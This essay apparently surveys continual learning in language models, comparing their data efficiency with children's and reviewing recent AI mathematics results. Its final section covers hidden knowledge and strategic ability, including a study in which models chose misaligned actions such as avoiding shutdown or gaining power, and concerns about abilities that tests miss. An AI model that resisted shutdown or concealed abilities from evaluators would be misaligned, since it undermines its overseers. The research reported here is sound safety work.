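If learning after release were necessary for progress in general, models without it should have stopped improving. They have continued to improve quickly. The research organization Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates a model's ability C and each benchmark's difficulty D from a formula of roughly this form:

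$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Here, *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Because the formula separates a model's ability from a benchmark's difficulty, Epoch can compare models tested on different benchmarks, including older models that were never tested on the newest ones.

Such an index rises when companies release better models, even if no model's weights change after release. Scores on individual benchmarks have risen quickly. In the 2025 interview with Big Technology Podcast, Amodei said that scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, had gone from about 3% to between 72% and 80% in roughly 18 months. He told Patel in February 2026 that scores on OSWorld, a test of using a computer, had gone from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. He quoted both starting figures from memory, but the gains are far too large for errors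 in those figures to matter.

Progress in 2026 also surprised people who follow it closely. In January, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) forecast the length of software tasks that models would be able to complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long the tasks take a person. By early March, its author considered the forecast clearly too low.

This is good evidence against the claim that progress would stall without continual learning. It is much weaker evidence about Patel's narrower claim, because a benchmark normally tests a model that has no history with the task. Suppose an assistant resolves 70% of supplier queries on its first day and still resolves 70% after six months, while a new employee goes from 40% to 90%. A first-day test would rank the assistant higher. If the next version resolved 85%, the index would record real progress, but the employee would still be better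 after six months. A version that resolved 95% would exceed the employee's six-month rate from its first day, without learning anything on the job.

A better model may also need less experience, because it can infer more from the firm's documents. But no model can infer a refund limit that changed yesterday and isn't written down anywhere.

Models with high scores can also fail to do useful work for other reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, wrote in December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent but had become less useful in many ways, and that he still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, told Patel that new models impress people at first but start to seem dumb after a month or so. He attributes this to weaknesses in their judgment and ability to check their own work. Some of what looks like a failure to learn on the job may therefore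 be poor judgment that was there on the first day. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to follow models and new employees through the same job for several months and see which improved.

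## Comparisons with human learners and experts

People learn a language, a trade and much about the world from a tiny fraction of the text used to train a model. They also keep learning for decades without losing most of what they knew. Both facts suggest that current training methods are missing something, but the size of the gap between people and models depends on what one counts.

### How much language people take in

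In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimated how many words a person hears and reads. A child hears at most about a million words a month, or about 200 million by age 20. Reading two or three books a week adds some 10 million words a year, which brings a very well-read 20-year-old to about 400 million. A child in a home with little conversation may hear only 100,000 words a month, which Frank rounds to 30 million by age 20. Dwarkesh Patel's estimate of 200 million words by adulthood, based on 2,000 words an hour, falls within this range.

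The figures for models come from a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, which the AI researcher Steven Byrnes disputed in the comments. It lists the training text of leading open models, from about 15 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 to 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Dividing these by the human totals gives the following ratios:

| Person | Words heard and read | Ratio at 15 trillion tokens | Ratio at 40 trillion tokens |
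|---|---|---|---|
| Very well-read 20-year-old | 400 million | 37,500 | 100,000 |
| Adult, in Patel's estimate | 200 million | 75,000 | 200,000 |
| 20-year-old who heard little language | 30 million | 500,000 | 1.3 million |
| Five-year-old who heard a lot | 60 million | 250,000 | 670,000 |

A token is usually a little shorter than a word, so these ratios are somewhat too high. Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold". For the adult in his comparison, that would require a model trained on around 200 trillion tokens.

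The ratios compare the amount of input, but what people and models learn from it also differs. The largest models know the founding years of hundreds of minor museums, which no 20-year-old does, so some of the extra text goes toward knowledge that people never acquire. Frank adds that researchers often give models hard reasoning problems, while they give children simple tasks with a lot of help. But he thinks a gap would remain if both were tested in the same way, because adults pass most of the tests that models pass. A child who has heard very little language can still learn the rules of a new board game. When Frank wrote in 2023, models trained on a human-sized amount of text could produce incoherent sentences at best.

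### Why people might need less

One explanation is that evolution gives people a head start. Infants might be born with some knowledge of objects, people and events, or with brain wiring that lets them acquire it quickly. The size of the genome limits how much knowledge could be inborn. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which holds two bits because there are four kinds, for a total of 6 billion bits. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. That is 25,000 synapses for every bit, so genes can't set the strength of each connection. Patel concludes that evolution supplied something like the settings and goals of training, and that the equivalent of training itself happens within each lifetime.

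A small amount of preparation can still speed up learning. The LessWrong post reports that Lee and colleagues first trained a model on about 160 million tokens of grid patterns generated by simple rules. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, even though the patterns contained no language. Training first on ten times as much web text helped less. The result makes a compact inborn head start plausible, although the gain is very small next to a ratio of 100,000.

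Patel also argues that a head start can't explain why models need so much data after pretraining. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn one more programming language, but developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples of a single skill. The LessWrong post replies that a pretrained model can often use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the manual once. Both observations are right, because models learn quickly from material in their prompts but need many examples to learn through changes to their weights. People seem able to make a lasting skill out of only a few examples.

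Sensory experience might also make up for the missing text. The LessWrong post estimates what the eyes send to the brain by age 12, using a million nerve fibers per eye, 10 bits per second per fiber, a factor of 1.2 for what the second eye adds, and 200 million waking seconds:

$$10^6 \times 10 \times 1.2 \times (2 \times 10^8) = 2.4 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

At about 4 bits per token, 40 trillion tokens contain 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child receives 15 times as much information as the model. In 2024, the computer scientist Yann LeCun assumed 80 bits per second per fiber, and under his assumptions the ratio is about 170.

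Patel and Byrnes both object that people who are blind from birth are about as capable as everyone else, except where a task needs sight. Byrnes thinks that vision supplies more than 99% of sensory data, so people without it should be far behind if the amount of data mattered. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in much less than 200 million words. These cases are strong evidence against explanations based on the volume of sensory data. They don't show whether handling real objects helps people learn what words mean, because blind and deaf people handle objects too.

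Brain size probably explains a little of the difference in data needed. If one synapse corresponds to one parameter, the brain is about 15 times as large as Claude Mythos, which is rumored to have 10 trillion parameters. But on the fitted curves, even unlimited parameters would cut the data needed only seven- or eightfold, reducing a ratio of 100,000 to between 12,000 and 14,000. The equivalence between synapses and parameters is also very uncertain. In one study, imitating a single nerve cell took an artificial network of five to eight layers.

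People may also learn more from each experience because they choose it. Frank notes that children hear much of their language in conversations they take part in. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes how a toddler with a new toy may try it out at random, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions or stop and imagine what else it could do. A model in pretraining, by contrast, gets the text its developers collected, in the order they chose.

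But learning by doing is not efficient on its own. Dupoux and colleagues call reinforcement learning notoriously wasteful of data, because a learner has far too many possible actions to try. They argue that people avoid this by combining learning by doing with learning by watching. Watching narrows down which actions are worth trying, and acting produces informative things to watch. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of the gap it accounts for.

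### The case that the gap is overstated

The LessWrong post argues that most of the apparent gap comes from unfair comparisons. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles and a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but the teenager has already spent more than 16 years learning how objects and people move. The software in a car also has to fit on a small computer, and smaller models need more data to reach the same performance. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at low precision.

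A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues shows how much people rely on what they already know. They altered a simple video game so that its ladders, keys and monsters were no longer recognizable. People took less than two minutes to finish the original game and more than twenty to finish the altered one. Most of the changes had little effect on a learning program that had never used such cues.

Byrnes accepts that the teenager's earlier life counts, but says this misses his point. If existing methods were good enough, someone could let a program explore virtual worlds and watch videos for the equivalent of 18 years, then teach it to drive in 30 hours. That would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done, so he infers that no such method exists. The post's author replied that a much larger model might learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, and gave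 this a probability of 60%. This accepts much of Byrnes's point, since two years is far more than 30 hours.

They also disagree about practice inside a model. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program, learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15. It did badly at games that require long exploration, scoring 100 on one where people score around 70,000. The LessWrong post cites such programs as evidence that known methods can learn from little data.

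Byrnes replies that imagined practice still counts as practice. The chess program AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself, and he would consider that number important even if all but 100 of them had been imaginary. People can't attend to other things while replaying a game in their heads, so they have limited time for it. A computer can do as much imagined practice as its owners will pay for. The post accepts this trade and predicts that most future savings in data will require more computing.

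### Training on a child's share of language

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train the best language model on 10 million or 100 million words. The larger amount is close to what a child hears by age 13. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* reports on the 2023 and 2024 rounds. The best entry in 2024 was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. One of the 2023 winners made extra examples by recombining sentences from the training text.

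Imitating childhood more directly seldom worked. Training on easy sentences before harder ones generally didn't improve the models, though one team did get better results by having its model guess missing nouns and verbs before other kinds of words. In 2024 the organizers let teams train on images as well as text, and no team beat the organizers' own models. This is weak evidence against the sensory explanation, since pictures with captions are a poor substitute for what a child sees and does. It also shows that more human-like data helps only if the training method can use it.

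Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, trained models under conditions closer to a real child's. They recorded 15 families for 12 to 14 hours a day during their children's first 1,000 days, and have so far trained models for eight of the children. Each model learned only from speech near one child, in the order the child heard it. The recordings contained 6 million to 27 million words per child. One child, whom they call Coral, heard around 10 million words a year, close to Frank's upper figure.

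The models started with random weights and no list of sounds or words. One part learned to sort 20-millisecond slices of speech into 512 kinds of sound, and another learned to predict which kind would come next. The researchers counted a word as learned once the model had confidently predicted most of its sounds on 15 occasions. After about 15 months of simulated time, Coral's model could distinguish 38 of the 39 basic sounds of English. Its vocabulary grew at nearly the same pace as the vocabulary Coral's caregivers reported. Across all eight children, each model and its child reached the same stages of vocabulary an average of 22 days apart.

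That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers adjusted the learning speed, amount of rehearsal and update size separately for each child. They also simplified the task by using a computer to regenerate clean speech from transcripts. The models learned what words sound like, whereas the caregivers reported which words a child understood.

At the end of each simulated day, Coral's model rehearsed speech from earlier days, with recent days more likely to come up. It struggled to learn words with five exposures or fewer and needed about 25 to 30 to do well. At that rate, it processed the equivalent of 250 million to 300 million tokens for every year of speech. The amount of fresh speech also mattered. With 30% of the daily recordings, the model learned only 80 of the 649 words on a standard list. A learner can evidently pick out thousands of words from one child's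 surroundings through prediction alone if it rehearses often enough. These results don't show whether it could also acquire grammar and reasoning from so little input. Feng and Frank's small models showed no clear gain in grammar from more varied speech.

### How people keep what they know

People forget a lot, but learning a new job doesn't usually make them forget how to do the old one. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed an explanation called complementary learning systems, in which the brain has two stores that learn at different speeds. The hippocampus, a structure deep inside the brain, can store a new experience almost at once. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns more slowly, as the hippocampus replays the new experience mixed in with others.

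The slow part prevents the kind of forgetting that McCloskey and Cohen found in their network. In the wholesale firm's two-weight model, training only on domestic refunds of 3 days ruined the estimate for foreign refunds. If a fast store had held the new cases and fed them to the model a few at a time, mixed with old foreign ones, the second weight would have risen as the first fell. Meanwhile, the firm could have answered questions about domestic refunds from the fast store. An assistant's notes could serve as the fast store and its weights as the slow part, and some newer methods, such as Google's sleep framework, do something similar.

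In Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the researcher Andrew Lampinen argues that the field has worried too much about forgetting. He cites studies in which a network that failed an old task still held most of the relevant information in its internal values, so retraining the last layers restored the skill. Large pretrained models also forget less than small ones trained from scratch, partly because updates for different tasks overlap less in wider networks. He points out that developers already train language models in several very different stages, which would be impossible if each stage erased the one before. He also considers loss of plasticity manageable, because common training techniques reduce it and it may depend on unnaturally abrupt changes between tasks.

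The argument from training stages is weaker than it looks because developers plan these stages, smooth the transitions between them and can repeat a stage that goes wrong. The wholesale firm's assistant would have to learn from whatever came in each month. O'Neill and colleagues' model had extensive pretraining and still got much worse at unrelated questions after learning twenty facts. But it was a small model, so Lampinen may be right about the largest ones.

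He thinks models still lack cumulative learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may then understand the earlier ones better. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, but this doesn't reliably make a new field easy for them to learn. They may do well at a new task within a prompt, but nobody has a general way to carry that gain over to later work. Preventing forgetting wouldn't solve this, because a model could keep every old skill and still learn its thousandth skill as slowly as its tenth.

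Lampinen suspects that the sharp boundary between the prompt and the weights is part of the problem. In the brain, connections change over timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime, and memories of single events can last for a minute or for decades. A language model has nothing between a prompt that disappears and weights that stay fixed. He acknowledges that combining notes, search and distillation might be enough, and that cost may be the main reason nobody has fully combined them.

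Dupoux and colleagues write that deployed models learn "essentially *nothing*", because engineers decide what to learn, collect the data and choose a training method, all of which a child does alone. Larger training sets can't fix this, since the world keeps changing and always contains cases that nobody collected. They propose, but have not yet tested, a controller that would monitor a system's errors and uncertainty and decide when the system should observe, act or rehearse. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, the researchers would develop this controller by a process like evolution, running simulated agents through millions of lifetimes and keeping the controllers whose agents learned best.

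### Practice and depth

Experts differ from well-read people mainly in what they can do with a problem in their own field. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged randomly, the master did no better than the beginner. The master's memory was ordinary, but years of play had taught him to see familiar groups of pieces as single units.

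The psychologist Anders Ericsson and his colleagues argued in 1993 that this kind of skill comes from deliberate practice, meaning years of work on one's own weaknesses with regular feedback. Later studies found that hours of practice explain only part of the difference between performers. Still, hardly anyone becomes an expert in several unrelated fields, because there isn't time.

Models know something about nearly every field, and where they are highly skilled, it is usually because developers gave them a great deal of practice. Patel describes job listings for specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files, or write realistic legal filings, for models to learn from. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, but a model may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. This resembles the practice with feedback that Ericsson described, except that repetition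 replaces a teacher who can see what the learner is doing wrong.

The inefficiency may not matter commercially. No person could read every public program on the internet before writing one, but Patel points out that an AI developer can pay for such training once and then use the resulting model in billions of sessions. He thinks the inefficiency matters more for jobs that regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data, and he includes software engineering among them.

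Storage capacity doesn't explain human expertise either. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used tests of what people could recognize or recall after reading, looking at pictures and similar tasks to estimate that a person holds about a billion bits in long-term memory. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a model with 500 million parameters could store as much, and one with a trillion parameters could store 2,000 times as much. The comparison is rough, since the two methods differ and neither measures skill. But a model with 500 million parameters is far worse at accounting than an experienced accountant, so the accountant's skill can't come mainly from the number of facts they remember.

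### Knowledge that specialists pass on in conversation

Models may also lack knowledge that experts never write down. The main example in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) is a paper claiming that the standard way of detecting gravitational waves couldn't work. Collins, a sociologist who has spent 45 years among physicists in this field, sent it to several of them. A university professor had written the paper, and one physicist called it professionally done, but none thought it worth following up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the citations formed a closed circle, and the style resembled old attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgments by talking to colleagues in small groups, which a language model can't join.

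Their other example is an early type of laser. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram naturally put its heavy capacitor, a part that stores electric charge, on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Groups in contact with a working laboratory copied the way it mounted the capacitor, upside down just above the electrode. This shortened the connecting wire, which reduced its inductance, its resistance to sudden changes in current. Many of these groups succeeded without knowing why the mounting mattered, and the explanation was published only later.

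Collins and Thorne agree that unwritten knowledge often gets written down eventually, but they say that new unwritten knowledge keeps appearing at the edge of a science, so a system that learns from text will always be behind there. They also attribute the apparent progress in models' reasoning mostly to people publishing more solutions for the models to draw on. This is hard to reconcile with models solving problems that nobody had solved before. Their account still allows for such cases, because they expect machines to contribute in sciences where everyone agrees on the rules and progress means solving many well-defined puzzles. They mention molecular biology, but much of mathematics fits the description better.

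Part of the barrier is also practical. Collins and Thorne count emails and messages between colleagues as a continuation of conversation, and a firm could give its assistant access to those. They accept that models will soon be able to learn from speech as well, but they worry that a model would take in talk indiscriminately, whereas a scientific community controls who joins its discussions. This is less of a problem for the wholesale firm, which could decide whose conversations the assistant learns from.

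### Whether wide knowledge leads to discoveries

A person who had memorized most of what people have written would probably notice connections that specialists miss. Patel asked why models had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question*. His example is a person who finds a cure by noticing that two different things cause the same symptom. The blogger who posted the question had joked in 2023 that models probably had made such connections but nobody had asked them, and was less sure by the time of the post.

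*LLM Daydreaming*, a 2025 essay on Gwern.net, suggests two reasons why AI models had yet to produce a major new idea. The first is that a model's weights are frozen, so it can't build on its own ideas. According to the essay, there is no known case of a person unable to form new memories producing a major new idea. The second is that models think only when given a task, whereas people's minds keep working in the background. The essay proposes a program that would repeatedly pick two stored facts at random, ask a model for a link between them, have another model judge the link, and save the good links to be combined with other facts.

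Comparing every pair of facts that a model knows would take a lot of computation, because n facts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A model with 7 billion parameters could store 1.5 billion facts, which form about 10¹⁸ pairs. Checking a million pairs a second would take roughly 36,000 years, and almost all of the pairs would be worthless. Knowing many facts is therefore not enough to discover how they fit together, which also takes good judgment about which ones to compare.

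In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had instead found existing solutions in papers. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, hadn't known of these solutions. Finding forgotten papers is a useful result of wide knowledge, but the people who wrote those papers made the discoveries.

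In May 2026, an unreleased model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats this as proof that AI systems can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. Such successes don't show how often models succeed, because OpenAI chose which results to announce.

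*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tried to measure this. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August for their interest and difficulty. Five AI systems each had a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). Epoch AI (2026) later counted 17 of the 68 as solved, though its list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI. All the solutions were more recent than the training data of every model Epoch AI had tested by October 29, so those models couldn't have memorized them.

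On October 6, OpenAI published a much larger collection of 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model and organized into 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that two of the most striking results, including one related to the Riemann hypothesis, didn't follow the standard procedure.

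People have checked only part of this work. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript, and it revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean by late November. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but he expects some serious errors. Even when a proof passes in Lean, a person must judge whether its assumptions are reasonable and whether the result matters.

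Many of the results may matter little. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a proof in Lean. Others were more enthusiastic, including the Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas, who spoke of a new era. Credit is also in dispute. Two mathematicians say that OpenAI used their data and ideas in its September solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. OpenAI denies this.

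Mathematicians are using these systems in their work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

Patel's question, as he worded it, is therefore out of date, at least for mathematics. It would still apply only if some of the new results were wrong, and a computer has checked the proofs of many of them. The results also weaken the argument that a system must keep learning to discover anything, because the average result took a few hours of thinking about one problem, without a long period of building up experience.

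A narrower version of Patel's question remains open. He had in mind a system that finds an unexpected connection while doing something else, whereas OpenAI's model was mostly working on problems it had been given. However, several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were so specific that the model had probably generated them itself, and OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked. Mathematics is also an unusually favorable field for AI models, because a proof can be checked without an experiment. Someone would still have to test a suspected cause on patients to find a cure, no matter how many medical papers the model had been trained on.

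The results also do not show that breadth was responsible. The model may have succeeded because it combined distant areas of mathematics, or because it had been trained intensively on mathematics and could run a long search. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare two models with equal training in mathematics, one of which had much less training in everything else. If the narrower model solved as many problems, wide knowledge would have contributed little to the result.

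## Tests for knowledge and strategic ability that a model does not show

The worry about hidden strategic ability rests on an argument with four steps:

1. By learning to predict such text, a model absorbs much of what people have written about planning, persuasion and AI itself.
2. Its weights hold more than its answers show.
3. It can combine pieces of information that lay scattered through its training text.
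4. It may therefore be able to plan and manipulate at a level that tests miss.

The conclusion doesn't follow automatically, because someone can know a lot about negotiation and still negotiate badly. But researchers have tested several of the claims that support it.

### Facts that a model stores but does not state

The best evidence that models hold more than they express comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They argue that asking a question once is a poor test of knowledge, because the answer can depend on the wording or on chance. Instead, they collect many possible answers and pair every right one with every wrong one. The model's knowledge of the fact is then

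$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The result depends on how one scores the answers. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the chance that it would generate the answer or the chance that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer is right. An internal score uses the model's hidden state, the numbers it computes while processing the question and answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to judge from these numbers whether an answer is right. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

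For example, they asked Google's Gemma 2 which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and its probabilities ranked only three of the eight pairs correctly. When they asked the model whether each answer was true, it got five pairs right. The probe got all eight right.

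The full test used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and added the right answer when it was missing. The probe showed more knowledge than any external score did for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. If the best external score ranked half the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean the probe ranked 70% correctly.

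In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. This limits the gain from sampling more answers. Picking the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, a relative gain of 12%. Adding the missing right answers to the sampled answers by hand raised accuracy to 32.0%.

The probe learned from labeled examples about other facts, so it couldn't have just memorized the test answers. Its success is better evidence of hidden knowledge than the traces of forgotten facts that O'Neill and colleagues measured, because the probe distinguishes right answers from plausible wrong ones. But it only recognizes answers it is given, which is easier than recalling them. The study also tested only small models because sampling and marking so many answers is expensive, so the gap in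 larger models is unknown.

### Why hidden facts are not hidden plans

A probe can find a fact because it has a short, fixed answer that researchers can look up, which a plan usually lacks. Suppose the wholesale firm's assistant is negotiating with a supplier and has to decide whether to mention a rival's offer. The best choice depends on what the supplier already knows, and the next choice depends on the supplier's reply. Researchers could train a probe to rank opening moves, but a good ranking wouldn't show that the assistant could handle the rest of the negotiation.

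The facts in *Inside-Out* are also hidden because the model fails to produce them, so it can't use them in its answers. A plan only has effects through what a model writes or does, so a planning skill that never influenced either would be harmless. A skill that appears in real use but not in tests would be worrying, and Gekhman and colleagues didn't study that case.

The models were better at judging answers than at producing them, which suggests one way that hidden knowledge could improve plans. If the same is true of plans, a program could have a model propose many plans, score them and carry out the best one. Testing a model on a single plan would then underestimate what the whole system could do. The gain from such ranking was small for facts, but that does not show how large it would be for plans.

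### Inferences from scattered training data

A model might also work out something that is not in any of its training documents. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the term out-of-context reasoning for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning, but that reasoning is in neither the prompt nor the written answer. For example, a user might ask who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born and tell the model to answer immediately. The model would have to link Swift to 1989 and 1989 to Camilo José Cela without writing down the year.

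Hundreds of the wholesale firm's old invoices might together imply the lowest price a supplier will accept, even if no single record states it. If the firm trained its assistant on those invoices, the assistant might learn the price without anyone realizing it.

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) gave the first detailed evidence that models can do this. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between various known cities and a city with a made-up name, such as "City 50337" for Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers from the hidden one, so no single statement revealed which city it was. When asked to identify the hidden city, the model named the right one 56% of the time across five hidden cities and ten training runs. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked about the local food, it gave the right choice an average probability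 of 57%, even when the alternatives came from neighboring countries.

Results on the other tasks were mixed. After training only on inputs and outputs, models could often write out a simple rule such as x + 14, but they had trouble with more complicated ones. When the data mixed two unnamed rules, models did poorly at identifying them, though better than the baseline. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

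The training data made the inference much easier. Each hidden city had about 5,000 examples in a similar form, whereas real hints would be rare and surrounded by unrelated text. Treutlein and colleagues thought that models at the time were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that mattered for safety.

Later work found that models can fail on a task that looks easier. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The four models had learned the individual facts and could usually combine them by reasoning in writing, but when they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance.

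One possible reason is that a model processes text through its layers in a fixed order, so it has to look up the spouse in an earlier layer than the birthplace. But if the order were the only problem, the facts would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy would be around 50%. When Balesni and colleagues forced one model to store the facts in the right order, it still failed.

Models could make the same kind of inference when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also often do it when one fact was invented and the other came from pretraining. For example, a model that had learned the invented fact that Kevin's favorite programming language was Python could often say who created that language. So tests with two new facts probably underestimate what models can do with facts they learned in pretraining. But a model that answers correctly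 about real facts may have memorized the answer.

These failure rates may also be out of date. In March 2026, Evans called recent tests by Ryan Greenblatt a notable update on earlier work on such questions. He also described a 2025 study by Ye and colleagues in which small models first memorized facts, then combined them in familiar ways, and only later in less familiar ways. A model that fails after brief training might therefore succeed after longer training.

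Models that connect scattered facts can connect them wrongly. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that good inferences and false ones come from the same tendency to associate concepts. In their experiments with five models, whether an inference was good or false depended on whether one concept really caused the other. For example, if three suppliers from one town happened to deliver late, the firm's assistant might wrongly expect a fourth supplier from that town to do the same. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues trained models on simple relations, such as a < b and b < c, and tested whether they could infer others, such as a < c. Performance varied with the complexity of the task.

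So models can draw some conclusions from scattered training data, but not reliably. A strategy might require dozens of such inferences about other people's knowledge and aims. Most of these experiments tested only one or two inferences, so they provide little evidence that a model could work out a whole strategy this way.

### Removing a subject from the training data

The most direct way to find out what a model learns from a subject in its training data is to remove the subject and train the model again. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the stricter of their two filtered versions, they removed every document that matched a list of terms closely enough, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

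Researchers used harmless questions about related biology to test models whose training data had been filtered. On the harder version of the test, which didn't show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of other subjects, they did as well as the unfiltered model. They were also slow to learn the missing subject later, even when trained on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

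*Connecting the Dots* raises the concern that a model might reconstruct a removed fact from hints in the remaining text. The filtered models evidently didn't reconstruct much, although about 92% of the documents remained in the training data. But the models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed more than they needed to, which would have removed many of the hints too. A larger model trained on more text might infer more.

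The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Removing a subject from training therefore doesn't stop a system from using information it finds through search. If the wholesale firm tests an assistant without its documents, the assistant could look much less capable than it would be at work.

Filtering seems to work less well on tendencies than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into harmful behavior than models trained with it. They suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not a general tendency that doesn't depend on such knowledge.

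Strategic ability would be hard to filter out for another reason. Bargaining, bluffing and planning appear in novels, news reports, court records and ordinary emails, so a filter that removed them all would remove much of human writing. Researchers therefore can't easily compare a model trained on text about strategy with one trained without it. They can more easily separate out text about AI.

### How text about AI affects a model's choices

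Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether stories and articles about AI influence how a model behaves in the role of an AI assistant. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, changing only the training text about AI. They gave each version thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one acceptable and one misaligned. The misaligned action went against the developers' intentions, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining power.

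For about two thirds of the scenarios, they had generated documents about AI systems in similar situations and added them to the training data of two versions. They generated no documents for the remaining scenarios. Before any post-training, the four versions chose the misaligned action this often:

| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios with similar documents | Scenarios without them |
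|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

In the last two rows, the extra documents made up only about 1% of the training data. A model guessing between two options would choose the misaligned one 50% of the time, so the 51% in the third row is no evidence that the model preferred misaligned actions. The increase from 45% also didn't carry over to the other scenarios. The evidence that the documents about well-behaved AI had an effect is much stronger, because the effect was large and carried over to those scenarios.

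Part of this effect lasted through later training in following instructions and avoiding harmful answers. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with extra documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. The version with extra documents about misaligned AI also ended up behaving better than the ordinary one, so bad examples don't necessarily make a model's final behavior worse. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run for each version, and they didn't include the reinforcement learning that frontier developers use.

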